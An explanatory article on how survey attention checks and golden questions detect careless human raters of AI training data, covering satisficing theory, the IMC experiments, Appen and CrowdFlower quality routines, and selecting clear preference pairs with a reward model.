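# Attention checks and golden questions: detecting careless raters of AI training data

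## Careless respondents and careless raters

An attention check is an item that a researcher places in a survey or online task to find out whether the person answering is paying attention. Survey researchers have long used several forms of these checks. Companies that build AI models have the same worry about raters, the people they pay to label, score or compare the items used to train or test a model. They usually check raters with golden questions, which have the same form as the rest of the work but have right answers that the company already knows. Researchers and companies both infer that someone who gets a known item wrong probably did not read the other items properly. This inference is less reliable than it looks, because people also get items wrong for reasons other than carelessness, and careless people sometimes get them right.

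### From a click to a reward model

Much of the rating work behind chatbots consists of comparing responses. A rater sees a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, and picks the better response. Suppose a parent asks the chatbot to explain to a seven-year-old why the sky is blue. Response A has three sentences, all correct. Response B has four warm, lively paragraphs, but the third falsely claims that the sky gets its colour from the sea. The company's instructions ask raters to pick the response that is more helpful overall, giving the most weight to factual accuracy, and its own experts prefer A.

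The company uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores each response to predict which of two responses people will prefer. It then trains the chatbot further to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that RLHF assumes that each rater has a preference, that the click records it, and that pooling many clicks recovers the truth when raters differ.

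The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point for A gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, so every careless click on B nudges the reward model towards long answers with mistakes.

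Companies still buy these comparisons. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the workers it reaches through data platforms. Some of the work is skilled and well paid. *Anthropic Reportedly Hired 1,000 Human Engineers to Train Claude Code* (Yang Liang, 2026) describes a project in which about 1,000 software engineers compare code from two models and choose the output they prefer. According to dev.ua, two of them put the pay at $280 for a task of about an hour, and some tasks needed further approval from Snorkel, the data company that runs the project.

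Careless ratings are hard to spot when the task is subjective. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) separates labelling tasks, which tend to be objective, such as saying what an image shows, from feedback tasks, which tend to be subjective, such as saying which response is better. Labelling a photograph of a cat as a dog is an error, but preferring the longer of two decent answers may not be.

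*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who either judges a pair properly or flips a coin. If θ is the share of pairs that the rater judges properly, and p is the probability that a careful rater picks A, this rater picks A with probability θp + (1 − θ)/2. A pure guesser has a θ of zero and picks A half the time, whatever the pair. If careful raters split 60 to 40 on each of 100 pairs, a careful rater will side with the majority about 60 times and a guesser about 50 times, each with a standard deviation of about five. A company that required 55 matches with the majority would reject about 13% of careful raters and keep about 18% of guessers. It would make far fewer mistakes with just ten pairs on which 95% of careful raters agree. If it required eight matches on those, it would reject about 1% of careful raters and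 keep about 5% of guessers.

The company also cannot judge raters by the finished chatbot. As Liu and colleagues note, its training data mix labels from many human and AI sources, so nobody can trace a fault in the chatbot to one rater's labels.

### Satisficing

Survey researchers' standard explanation for careless answers is "satisficing", a word the economist Herbert Simon introduced in 1956 for settling on an option that is good enough. The psychologist Jon Krosnick (1991) applied the idea to surveys in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*. He argued that some respondents give a satisfactory answer when the best one would take substantial mental effort.

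Answering a question properly takes four steps: understanding it, searching memory for relevant information, combining that information into a judgement, and choosing among the options. In weak satisficing, a respondent goes through all four steps less thoroughly, and may take the first acceptable option or tend to agree with any statement in the question. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips one or more steps. Symptoms include giving every item in a list the same rating, answering "don't know" to avoid forming an opinion, and choosing at random, which Krosnick called "mental coin-flipping".

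Three conditions make satisficing more likely, and Krosnick combined them in a fraction:

likelihood of satisficing = (a₁ × task difficulty) / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights. The fraction has no upper limit, so it works better as an index than as a literal probability. The conditions multiply, so doubling the difficulty while halving the motivation quadruples the index. A bored person may therefore do well enough on easy questions but badly on hard ones.

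Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, reviewed 141 articles published between 1987 and 2015 and described the evidence for satisficing theory as mixed. This is partly because researchers seldom observe satisficing directly. They count symptoms of it, such as "don't know" answers, but these can have other causes, since some people who give that answer really don't know.

The theory applies fairly directly to raters. A rater has to understand the prompt, read two responses, recall or look up enough to test their claims, compare the responses and record a judgement. Long responses make the task harder, and raters are less motivated by the hundredth pair of the day. Eckman and colleagues warn that repetition can make labellers even more prone to fatigue and boredom than survey respondents.

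A rater who satisfices weakly skims both responses and relies on cues that are easy to notice, such as length or a confident tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both among the common sources of error in preference data, since longer answers look more helpful and fluent wrong answers can win. In the blue-sky pair, this rater will probably choose B. A rater who satisfices strongly reads neither response. They might click the left-hand response every time or alternate between left and right, and will choose B about half the time.

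Strong satisficing in the form of random clicking mostly adds noise to the data. If half of all clicks are random, a pair that splits careful raters 90 to 10 will split 70 to 30, so the majority still picks the better response. Weak satisficing biases the data, because thousands of raters who take the same shortcut err in the same direction, and the reward model learns the shortcut. Liu and colleagues' second model shrinks the score gap between the two responses as effort falls, so a choice that careful raters would make 88% of the time is made 73% of the time at half effort. This describes a rater whose judgement has become less precise, but neither of their models covers a rater who consistently prefers the longer text.

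Some evidence suggests that low-quality ratings are skewed in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Inconsistent raters are not necessarily careless, though, and it is not yet known whether removing them produces a better reward model.

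### Four reasons for a wrong label

Suppose that four raters look at the blue-sky pair and all four choose B.

The first rater carelessly read only the opening lines of each response and chose B because it was longer and friendlier. The second read every word but lacked the knowledge the task required, believing that the sky reflects the sea. The third noticed the mistake but misunderstood the instructions, taking "helpful" to mean whatever a child would enjoy most. The fourth noticed the mistake and understood the instructions, but judged that one false aside does a child less harm than an explanation too bare to follow. The company's experts weigh the two faults differently, so this is an honest disagreement that more effort would not remove.

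The company sees four identical clicks, although each calls for a different response.

| Reason for choosing B | Would the rater choose B again next week? | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carelessness | Half the time for a coin-flipper; nearly always for someone who goes by length | More effort, through better pay, checks or shorter sessions |
| Lack of skill | Yes | Training, or a different rater |
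| Misunderstood instructions | Yes, until someone corrects the misreading | Clearer instructions |
| Honest disagreement | Usually | Nothing needs repair; the company can record that careful people differ |

Asking the same question twice exposes only some of these raters. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own interpretation consistently and so pass the test.

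*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical framework that splits the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies, and passing lapses, such as those from fatigue or distraction. For subjective tasks, it adds the rater's own settled view of the right label. The framework has no separate term for carelessness. A single tired slip counts as a lapse, but habitual carelessness is grouped with lack of expertise under stable tendencies. A lazy rater and an unskilled one can look the same from the labels alone, because both are wrong more often than other people.

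When Chew and colleagues applied their model to real data, error depended more on the items than on the raters. Four raters judged whether one statement followed from another in each of 500 items. On the model's scale, the standard deviation of error was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between raters and 0.22 between trials. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. Four is a small number of raters from which to estimate how much people differ, and the measure of ambiguity came partly from the raters' own answers, so some of its link to error is circular. Even so, a company that blames raters for every wrong label will often blame them for errors caused by bad items.

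Wildly inconsistent scores don't prove carelessness either. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They call this a non-attitude, meaning that the rater had no preference to report but had to enter something. A sceptic could call it strong satisficing, since the three scores fit either explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, but this is weak evidence against carelessness if careless people pass the checks easily.

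### Detection and deterrence

A check can detect careless people, so that a researcher can drop their answers or a company can stop sending them work. It can also deter carelessness, because people may be more careful when they know that someone is checking. A secret check can only detect carelessness, since raters must know about a check to be deterred by it. An announced check may deter carelessness even if it never catches anyone, provided that raters believe the announcement and cannot tell which items are the checks.

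A check can fail a careful person, which is a false alarm, or pass a careless one, which is a miss. Imagine 1,000 raters, 100 of them careless, and a check that 60% of the careless and 5% of the careful fail. It catches 60 careless raters, misses 40, and raises 45 false alarms, so more than two in five of those who fail were careful. False alarms make up a larger share of the failures when carelessness is rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 raters were careless, 12 careless raters and 49 careful ones would fail the same check.

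If the company used the blue-sky pair as a golden question, all four raters who chose B would fail, and three of those failures would be false alarms. Finding the second and third raters may still be useful, because they need training and clearer instructions, but it would be a mistake to dismiss them for laziness. A rater who flips a coin has an even chance of passing any single question with two options.

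### What a rater stands to gain

Many survey respondents answer as a favour, or for a flat fee that doesn't depend on their answers. They gain nothing by passing a check, so they have little reason to look out for checks or learn to recognise them. The distinction between respondents and raters is not sharp, since some respondents are professionals too, and Eckman and colleagues observe that platforms for data work often recruit people in much the same way as opt-in surveys do.

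A rater's pay or further work may depend on the result. Liu and colleagues treat this arrangement as a game in which the company can see a rater's answers but not the effort behind them. The company first announces a base wage and a bonus for raters whose answers to the golden questions pass a test. The rater then decides how much effort to make, weighing the money against the work.

A bonus of this kind raises motivation, which is in the denominator of Krosnick's fraction, so it should reduce satisficing. But it rewards passing the test, so a rater who has learned to recognise the golden questions and reads only those earns the same bonus as one who reads everything. It also discourages honest disagreement. After losing a bonus for choosing B, the fourth rater in the blue-sky example has good reason to choose A next time, even without changing their mind.

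## Attention checks in surveys and what they measure

Experiments on survey respondents show fairly well what an attention check measures when few people are trying to beat it, because most respondents gain little by passing.

### Four kinds of check

An instructed item tells respondents which answer to choose. In *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018) placed this one among real questions about behaviour at work, which used the same 1 to 7 scale: "For this question, please select number two to demonstrate your attention."

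A bogus item is a statement so absurd or obvious that nearly everyone should answer it the same way. *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys* (Shamon and Berning, 2020) gives an absurd example from 1989, "I was born on February 30th". Lundmark, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures*, gave a German panel an obvious one, "I am currently taking part in a survey".

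An instructional manipulation check (IMC) looks like an ordinary question, but its text tells the reader to ignore the apparent question and do something else. *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced the method with a screen that seemed to ask which sports the reader plays, but a block of instructions told the reader to click on the screen's title instead.

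A comprehension check is a factual question about something the respondent has just read. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on referral bonuses for an email service. Some people read a scenario in which they sent the invitations, and others read one in which a friend did. The check asked who had sent them. Psychologists call a comprehension check a manipulation check when it asks about the detail that differs between the groups. Despite the similar name, a manipulation check works differently from an IMC.

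The checks differ in how easily someone can pass by clicking at random, and in which of the four steps of answering they test.

| Check | Chance that a random clicker passes | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed item | 1 in 7 on a seven-point scale | Reading the item and choosing an option |
| Bogus item | 3 in 7 if any degree of disagreement counts as a pass; 1 in 7 if only "strongly disagree" does | All four steps, though the memory search and the judgement are very easy |
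| IMC | Close to zero if it requires an unusual action | Reading the instructions and following them |
| Comprehension check | 1 in 2 with two options | Understanding the material and remembering it |

Shamon and Berning point out that an instructed item lets the respondent skip the middle two steps of answering a question, searching memory and forming a judgement. Someone can therefore pass it and still give no thought to the real questions. Rettig and Blom, in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, used an instructional manipulation check (IMC) that was almost impossible to pass by accident, because it told respondents to click on the survey's logo, which normally does nothing.

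These odds assume that a careless person chooses each option equally often. Someone who gives every item the same rating will pass an instructed item only if it calls for that rating. Kung and colleagues used two instructed items, one calling for a two and the other for a six. A person who clicked the same number throughout would fail at least one, and a random clicker had a 1 in 49 chance of passing both.

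### The experiments behind the IMC

Many psychology experiments depend on changing a word or two in a text, so participants who skim can hide a real effect. Oppenheimer and colleagues designed the instructional manipulation check (IMC) to identify them. In the first version, on paper, readers had to write "I read the instructions" on the page. Among 336 Stanford students considering a major or minor in psychology, 17.5% failed, compared with 28.7% of 87 people with no such plans. In a third group, 57 students who also had no such plans but worked under supervision, only 14.0% failed. This pattern suggests that effort affects failure rates, although students drawn to psychology may differ from others in more than motivation.

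Study 1 tested whether people who fail an IMC also miss details elsewhere. At New York University, 213 people answered two questions adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. In the first, they imagined being on a hot beach and said how much they would pay for a soda that a companion offered to fetch. The soda came from a run-down grocery store in one version and a fancy resort in the other. People usually say they would pay more for the resort's soda, but only if they notice where it comes from.

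The second question described a football game on a freezing day. In one version the reader had paid a lot for a ticket, and in the other a friend had given it to them. People tend to be keener to go if they have paid, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. The IMC came after both questions, so it could not have influenced the answers.

In the sample, 46% failed the IMC. Across the whole sample, the source of the soda made no detectable difference to the price people offered. Those who passed offered an average of $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Those who failed offered $2.43 and $3.05, a difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. The ticket question showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Having paid raised willingness to go, on a nine-point scale, by 0.82 points among those who passed, just short of statistical significance,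 and by 0.22 points among those who failed.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if it is the same size in both. To show that the effects differ, researchers have to test the difference between them, called an interaction. For the soda question, the interaction was not significant (p = 0.125, meaning that if the effects did not really differ, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight). The evidence for an interaction was weaker still for the ticket question (p = 0.349).

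Oppenheimer and colleagues blamed the wide spread in the prices offered by people who failed the check. The variance of those prices was about 26, compared with 3.5 among people who passed. This spread supports their claim that people who fail add noise to the data, but it also makes the size of the soda effect among them very uncertain. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about two dollars either way, which is wide enough to include the 99-cent effect found among those who passed.

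The same study offers better evidence from a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking. Some of its items are worded in reverse, so a person who reads them properly will tend to agree with one set and disagree with the other. The correlation between the two sets was −0.57 among those who passed and a significantly weaker −0.28 among those who failed. Those who failed also finished faster, averaging 153 seconds compared with 191 for those who passed. Yet both groups described themselves as equally motivated, so asking people whether they are trying may be a poor way to find careless respondents.

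People who fail IMCs may simply be the sort of people who don't care where a drink comes from. Study 2 addressed this possibility by putting the IMC first and making anyone who failed try again until they passed. Of 144 people, 50 (35%) failed at first. Most of them passed on the second attempt, though one person needed five.

This time the soda effect appeared in both groups. Those who initially failed offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, while those who passed immediately offered $2.96 and $2.02. The two groups were also about equally consistent on the reverse-worded items. This suggests that the people who failed had been skimming, and that they answered much like everyone else once they had to read. However, Study 2 had no group that failed and then continued without a retry, so the evidence that the retry changed their behaviour comes from comparing two separate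 samples.

Oppenheimer and colleagues used the instructional manipulation check (IMC) to detect careless people in Study 1 and to make them careful in Study 2. They recommended the second use where possible because it keeps everyone in the sample. They also warned that researchers learn little from an IMC unless reading it is similar to reading the rest of the survey. For surveys made up of rating scales, they devised a short version that showed a scale with no question and told people to click a small blue circle instead. About 7% of more than 1,000 students clicked the scale anyway.

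### What a pass predicts

If instructional manipulation checks (IMCs) measure carefulness, people who fail them should also look careless on other measures. *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Instructional Manipulation Checks* (2024) tested this in two samples totalling 762 people. IMC results agreed poorly with other measures of carelessness and only weakly predicted who would be unable to recognise the study's content. They added no information beyond existing measures, and the paper recommends against using IMCs to screen respondents.

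People can pass an instructional manipulation check (IMC) without reading much of it, and can fail one after reading it thoroughly. Babakhani, Paas and Dolnicar (2022), in *Do instructional manipulation checks measure inattention or miscomprehension?*, tracked the eye movements of 21 university staff and students during a survey that included a 105-word IMC ending with an instruction to skip the question. Fifteen people passed, but only five of them read the text thoroughly. One passed after looking at it for less than eight seconds, when an average reader would need about 21. Of the six who failed, four had read the text thoroughly. The sample is tiny, but the eye tracking is direct evidence that both can happen.

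People who satisfice only weakly can also pass attention checks. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2016) cites Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) for this point. These respondents may read closely enough to catch the instruction, then give the next question little thought.

The share of respondents who fail, and so appear careless, also depends heavily on the check. Lundmark, Silber and colleagues randomly assigned different checks to about 2,900 members of the German panel, so the groups should have been about equally attentive. One group had to answer "Strongly disagree" to the statement "I am an attentive person", whatever they thought, and 33.4% failed. The failure rate was 18.0% for the bogus item about taking part in a survey, 2.2% for adding two and three, and 0.4% for counting the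 zeros in a table.

The two number tasks may make people look more attentive than they are, because a table of digits stands out even to someone who is skimming. But contradictory instructions are another explanation, besides carelessness, for the high failure rate on the instructed item. In a second experiment, with about 3,800 members of a Swedish panel, Lundmark, Silber and colleagues compared checks that had contradictory instructions with versions that didn't. The contradictions lowered the pass rate by 22 percentage points.

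The Swedish respondents also took a second, randomly chosen type of check later in the survey. Of those who had failed the first check, 74% passed the second, compared with 86% of those who had passed the first. The first result explained only about 2% of the variation in the second, so a single check is a poor predictor of how someone will behave a few pages later. Lundmark, Silber and colleagues concluded that none of their checks identified people who gave poor data, but they tested data quality fairly narrowly, using the share of questions left blank and the response to an experiment within the survey.

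Some checks look better in a much larger collection of experiments. Between 2015 and 2019, four laboratories studied 20 newly discovered psychological effects in online panels, and each study included an attention check after the experiment. One laboratory had deleted everyone who failed, which left Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues with 66 data collections and 194,433 respondents, of whom 40% had failed.

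On average, the experimental treatments had an effect of 0.05 in the full sample, 0.06 among those who passed and 0.02 among those who failed. People who failed were less responsive, but they had not ignored the material altogether. Excluding them made little difference to the conclusions. Of the 66 effects, 57 were significant in the full sample and 57 were significant without those who failed, because two effects gained significance and two lost it. To raise the average effect from 0.05 to 0.06, the researchers would have had to discard about 77,000 completed interviews.

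The kind of check made a large difference. The comprehension checks did best, with a treatment effect 0.08 larger among people who passed than among those who failed. The gap was 0.04 for a blunt instructed item, and 0.02, which was not significant, for a question asking people whether their data deserved to be included. There was no gap for a subtle trap much like the original IMC, which seemed to ask about everyday activities but told people to tick only the last option and write that they had read the instructions.

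A comprehension check with two options is the easiest of these checks to pass by guessing, but it predicted best, probably because it covers the material on which the experiment depends. A person who didn't notice who sent the invitations can't react to that detail, however carefully they read everything else. Oppenheimer and colleagues similarly warned that a check should resemble the rest of the survey. Some of the difference between kinds of check may still come from the experiments in which they appeared.

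*On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* describes two sources of error. People may answer carelessly, or they may fail to take in the experimental material and then answer in good faith. A comprehension check can reveal the second problem, but an instructed item on a later page may miss it.

Comprehension checks test memory and ability as well as attention. Rettig and Blom warn that excluding everyone who fails may remove attentive people who did not understand the text. Researchers would then overestimate how well a complicated text works on the general public.

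Some good evidence also supports simple checks. Kam and Chan (2018), in *Examination of the validity of instructed response items in identifying careless respondents*, found that the negative correlation between regular and reverse-worded items grew stronger as they excluded people using increasingly strict cut-offs. This is what should happen if the remaining people are reading more carefully. *Attention! Do We Really Need Attention Checks?* (2024) reports five online studies, with 1,519 people in total, in which participants repeatedly made the same kind of choice. Those who passed a simple attention check reproduced the results of three earlier laboratory studies, and those who failed did not.

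These results support short instructions or questions about the material more than long traps. They give little support for assuming that everyone who passes a check is careful.

Excluding everyone who fails a check can also distort a sample. Rettig and Blom found that attention varied with age, gender, education, survey experience and device, so the people who remain may no longer represent the population. *Attention by design* (2017) reports that checks removed more than 70% of some samples. In a review of the field, *Measuring Attentiveness in Self-Administered Surveys* (2024), Berinsky, Frydman and colleagues note that removing inattentive people can improve data quality but may also introduce bias. They add that validating checks and choosing a cut-off remain difficult.

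### Whether a check changes later answers

A check may also affect the answers that follow it. A respondent who spots a trap learns that someone is checking their attention and that a question may have a hidden purpose. This could make them more careful, annoy them, or make them suspicious of ordinary questions.

Hauser and Schwarz tested this in 2015 with reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and people have to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100. People did better on such problems if they had answered an IMC first. In a second experiment, answering an IMC first had a similar benefit for problems about probability.

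The benefit does not seem to extend to ordinary survey questions. Hauser and colleagues ran two surveys, with 798 and 397 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They placed an IMC either before or after 12 small experiments on how the form of a question changes the answers. One asked whether the government should make sure that everyone has adequate housing. When the IMC came last, 49% of people said it should if that option was listed first, and 36% if it was listed second. Taking the first acceptable option is a classic sign of satisficing, so a check that made people more careful should have reduced this gap, but putting the IMC first had no detectable effect on it.

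The position of the IMC seemed to matter in only one of the 12 experiments, on how important television is in people's leisure time. Even there the evidence was marginal (p = 0.075), and chance alone would produce about one result that strong in 12 tests. The surveys had a good chance of detecting a modest effect but could have missed a small one. Hauser and colleagues suggest that reasoning problems look tricky and have a right answer people can work out, whereas opinion questions give people no reason to suspect a mistake.

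These findings may be consistent with Study 2 from 2009, in which an early IMC apparently made careless people careful. Hauser and colleagues analysed only people who passed the IMC, more than nine in ten of these paid workers, whereas the people who seemed to improve in Study 2 had failed it and had to try again. An early check may therefore help mainly by getting people who are skimming to read carefully, with little effect on those who were already reading.

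Kung and colleagues tested whether attention checks make people overthink a questionnaire and answer it differently. They gave a 24-item scale about behaviour at work to 451 Mechanical Turk workers, with or without two instructed items. In a second study, 365 workers answered the same scale with or without an IMC beforehand. Average scores barely differed, at 5.64 with the instructed items and 5.54 without, and 5.33 with the IMC and 5.29 without. Statistical tests of whether people interpreted the items the same way showed a difference for only one item, in the first study. The scale mostly describes concrete behaviour, such as not taking extra breaks, so the result may not hold for more ambiguous questions.

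Shamon and Berning compared surveys with and without attention checks on how many people dropped out, how many questions people skipped, and how reliable and valid the answers were. They used two samples, one from a paid commercial panel and one from a volunteer panel. The checks had a positive effect in both samples and tended to motivate people rather than put them off.

Any improvement after a check or a warning is hard to interpret. Rettig and Blom note that warnings appear to increase attention, but that people may only be looking out for further checks. More checks alone can't distinguish that from more careful answering, so researchers need a separate measure, such as the reasoning problems Hauser and Schwarz used.

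Rating AI responses can resemble either kind of task. Finding the false claim in the blue-sky pair is like solving a reasoning problem because it has a right answer and a tempting wrong one, while choosing between two decent poems is more like giving an opinion. If Hauser and colleagues' explanation is correct, a visible check should help more with the blue-sky pair than with the poems, although they tested neither kind of rating.

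### Choosing checks for a survey

*Attention checks and how to use them* (2023), a review by Muszyński, recommends using more than one check, especially in a long survey, because attention comes and goes and the result of one check only weakly predicts the result of the next. Extra checks also reduce the number of careless people who pass by luck. But each added check gives careful people another chance to slip, and excluding anyone who fails even one would remove more of them, so researchers need to decide in advance how many failures to allow.

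The review advises against long IMCs, which test patience and comprehension as well as attention. It recommends covert checks instead, which are hard to recognise, partly because people sometimes refuse to obey a check they have noticed. An absurd statement such as the one about February 30th is not very covert, since it may alert someone who is only skimming. A question about the survey's own material can blend in better. But to get the kind of improvement seen in Study 2, a researcher has to tell people when they have failed, which reveals the check.

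Muszyński also recommends combining checks with other evidence, such as the time spent on each item, and examining all the data before excluding anyone. Babakhani and colleagues suggest that time can help explain a failed check, since a quick failure points to inattention and a slow one to misunderstanding. Time is less useful on its own. Rettig and Blom found a strong link between speed and attention, but no single time limit worked well, because any fixed limit tends to misclassify fast readers as careless.

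## Golden questions and how they are chosen

In the survey experiments, attention checks about the material itself best predicted how people would respond. Golden questions are even closer to the task because they are pieces of the real work. Suitable ones are hard to find because many preference pairs have no clear answer, and many of those that do are so easy that a careless rater gets them right.

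### Scoring raters during the job

Appen, which runs labelling work for other companies, calls golden questions "test questions". Its *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes how a customer sets them up. The customer picks items from its own data, marks the right answer to each and writes a reason for it. Raters first take a quiz that contains only golden questions. Those who reach the minimum accuracy the customer chose go on to the real work, where further golden questions appear at a set rate, such as one on every page.

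A rater's score is the percentage of golden questions answered correctly so far. If it falls below the minimum, Appen removes the rater from the job and, according to Appen's *Quality Management*, leaves that person's labels out of the final data. Each mistake lowers the score more for newcomers, who have answered fewer golden questions. With a 70% minimum, two more mistakes would remove a rater with 8 correct answers out of 10, whose score would fall to 67%, but not one with 40 out of 50, whose score would fall to 77%.

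Other systems are more lenient. *Review annotations in Label Studio* describes how HumanSignal's program for managing labelling projects gives raters a score between 0 and 1 for how well their labels agree with the known answers. The program can automatically pause anyone who scores too low. Paused raters can't start new work, but in some projects they can correct labels that a reviewer has sent back. They return to normal work once they meet the project's standard. A company can also use the score to decide who gets a bonus, as Liu and colleagues propose.

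Golden questions can train raters as well as test them. When a rater gets one wrong, Appen normally shows the right answer and the customer's reason for it. This also reveals which item was the test, and raters could share the answer with each other. Customers can therefore hide the answers, which keeps raters from finding out that the item was a test but also from learning from the mistake. Raters who see the answer can contest it, and Appen adjusts their scores if the customer changes its mind.

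Appen shows each golden question to a rater only once, so a job needs many of them. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100. If a customer has 60, uses ten in the quiz and puts one on every page of ten items, a rater will run out after 50 pages, having labelled 450 real items. The customer then has to stop that rater or let them carry on unchecked.

### Lessons from early crowdsourcing

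Much of this routine is older than chatbots. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) described a similar routine at CrowdFlower, a company that ran small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk and other sources of labour. CrowdFlower used workers' scores on golden questions while they were still working, whereas some earlier projects had kept the questions secret and used the scores only afterwards. One of those projects sorted films by rating, and its accuracy rose from 95% to 99.8% when it gave less weight to workers who made more errors on golden questions.

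Workers on CrowdFlower judged whether products from an online shop matched a search. An iPhone case, for example, did not match a search for "iphone". Workers had to get through 20 golden items before they could start, and after that five in every 25 items were golden. Anyone who made a mistake saw an explanation. Those with poor accuracy got a warning to reread the instructions, and CrowdFlower blocked them if they didn't improve.

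Le and colleagues noticed that workers learned which answer was usually right. To study this, they randomly divided 255 workers among five versions of the task. About 83% of the real items were "not matching", but the share of golden questions with that answer ranged from 8% to 84% across the versions.

Individual accuracy rose from 69% to 79% as the golden questions came closer to the real mix of answers, though a worker who answered "not matching" every time would have scored 83%. The company chose its final labels by majority vote among several workers. These labels were most accurate, at 87.67%, when "matching" and "not matching" were about equally common among the golden questions, compared with 85% when the golden questions resembled the real mix. Le and colleagues concluded that workers given a lopsided set learn to expect the common answer and miss the exceptions.

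The evidence for this is weak. Only 17 to 37 workers in each version passed the training, and Le and colleagues did not test whether a difference of less than three percentage points could be due to chance. The advice has lasted anyway, and Appen tells customers with yes-or-no tasks to provide equal numbers of golden questions with each answer.

Another reason to balance the set is that someone who always gives the same answer can pass a lopsided one. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a study in which people rated the harmfulness of images from AI models, with five attention checks among the images. The researchers worried that a person could pass the checks by choosing "Not harmful" nearly every time, so they manually reviewed the work of anyone who had chosen it more than 35 times.

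Golden questions also take time to write. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed a way of producing them in bulk, called programmatic gold. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, people first check by hand which alterations to make, and these are then applied to items that already have labels. In the shopping task, for example, a program could take a camera that matches its search and replace it with a camera bag. The right answer changes from "matching" to "not matching", and the new item still looks like the others.

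A cheaper way to get golden questions is to use ones that earlier raters agreed on. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) describes a project that asked people in several countries to label online posts. The researchers chose golden questions from posts on which everyone in every country had agreed, first in a pilot study and later in the main one. Unanimity means little if only a few people have answered. Three people answering a yes-or-no question by flipping coins will all agree one time in four, while ten will all agree only one time in 512.

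### Two criteria for preference pairs

Golden questions are harder to find for preference data than for search results, because people can reasonably prefer different responses. Liu and colleagues say a golden question should have a nearly certain answer and the same form as the real work.

Their argument for certainty rests on the earlier formula for a rater who judges a share θ of the pairs properly and flips a coin on the rest. If p is the probability that a careful rater picks A, the formula can be rearranged as:

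probability of picking A = 1/2 + θ × (p − 1/2)

The rater's effort, θ, affects the answer only when p differs from a half, and the effect grows with the difference. This is why, in the earlier example, ten clear pairs exposed guessers better than 100 divisive ones.

Using questions with certain answers also avoids penalising raters for honest disagreement. Liu and colleagues add that more effort should make a rater more likely to give the correct answer, but on a controversial pair it is hard to say which answer is correct. In their example, two essays on the history of the bed both go from simple platforms to canopy beds to adjustable ones, and neither essay is clearly better.

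Unclear pairs are common. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports that many pairs in its data pool were "extremely ambiguous". Its team discarded pairs when annotators couldn't tell which response was better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference data often have no true labels. A company that wants golden questions therefore has to search for pairs with a clear answer.

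The argument for giving golden questions the same form as the other questions is that raters who recognise them can save their effort for them. The company wants to know the formula's θ for the whole job but measures it only on the golden questions.

An instructed item, such as "please select Response 2", has a certain answer, but it doesn't look like the real work, so anyone who reads it can tell it is a check. Liu and colleagues compared such items with golden questions in an experiment on paid raters. They also want golden questions to have a mix of topics and difficulty similar to that of the real work. A rater who is careful with recipes may be less careful with computer code.

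### Choosing pairs with a reward model

Liu and colleagues use an existing reward model to search for clear pairs. They put the model's scores for the two responses into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives p, the estimated probability that people will prefer response 1. The next step is to measure how far p is from an even split:

certainty = 2 × |1/2 − p|

Certainty is 0 when p is 0.5 and approaches 1 as p nears 0 or 1. If response 1 scores four points more than response 2, p is 0.98 and certainty is 0.96. If it scores only 0.2 points more, p is 0.55 and certainty is 0.10. The first pair is a good candidate for a golden question, but the second is not, because p is close to 0.5. Certainty rises with the difference in scores, so ranking pairs by either one gives the same order.

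The company ranks all its unlabelled pairs in this way and keeps as many of the top pairs as it needs. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts then screen these candidates. The method needs no labels in advance, and the chosen pairs look like the rest of the work because they come from the same batch.

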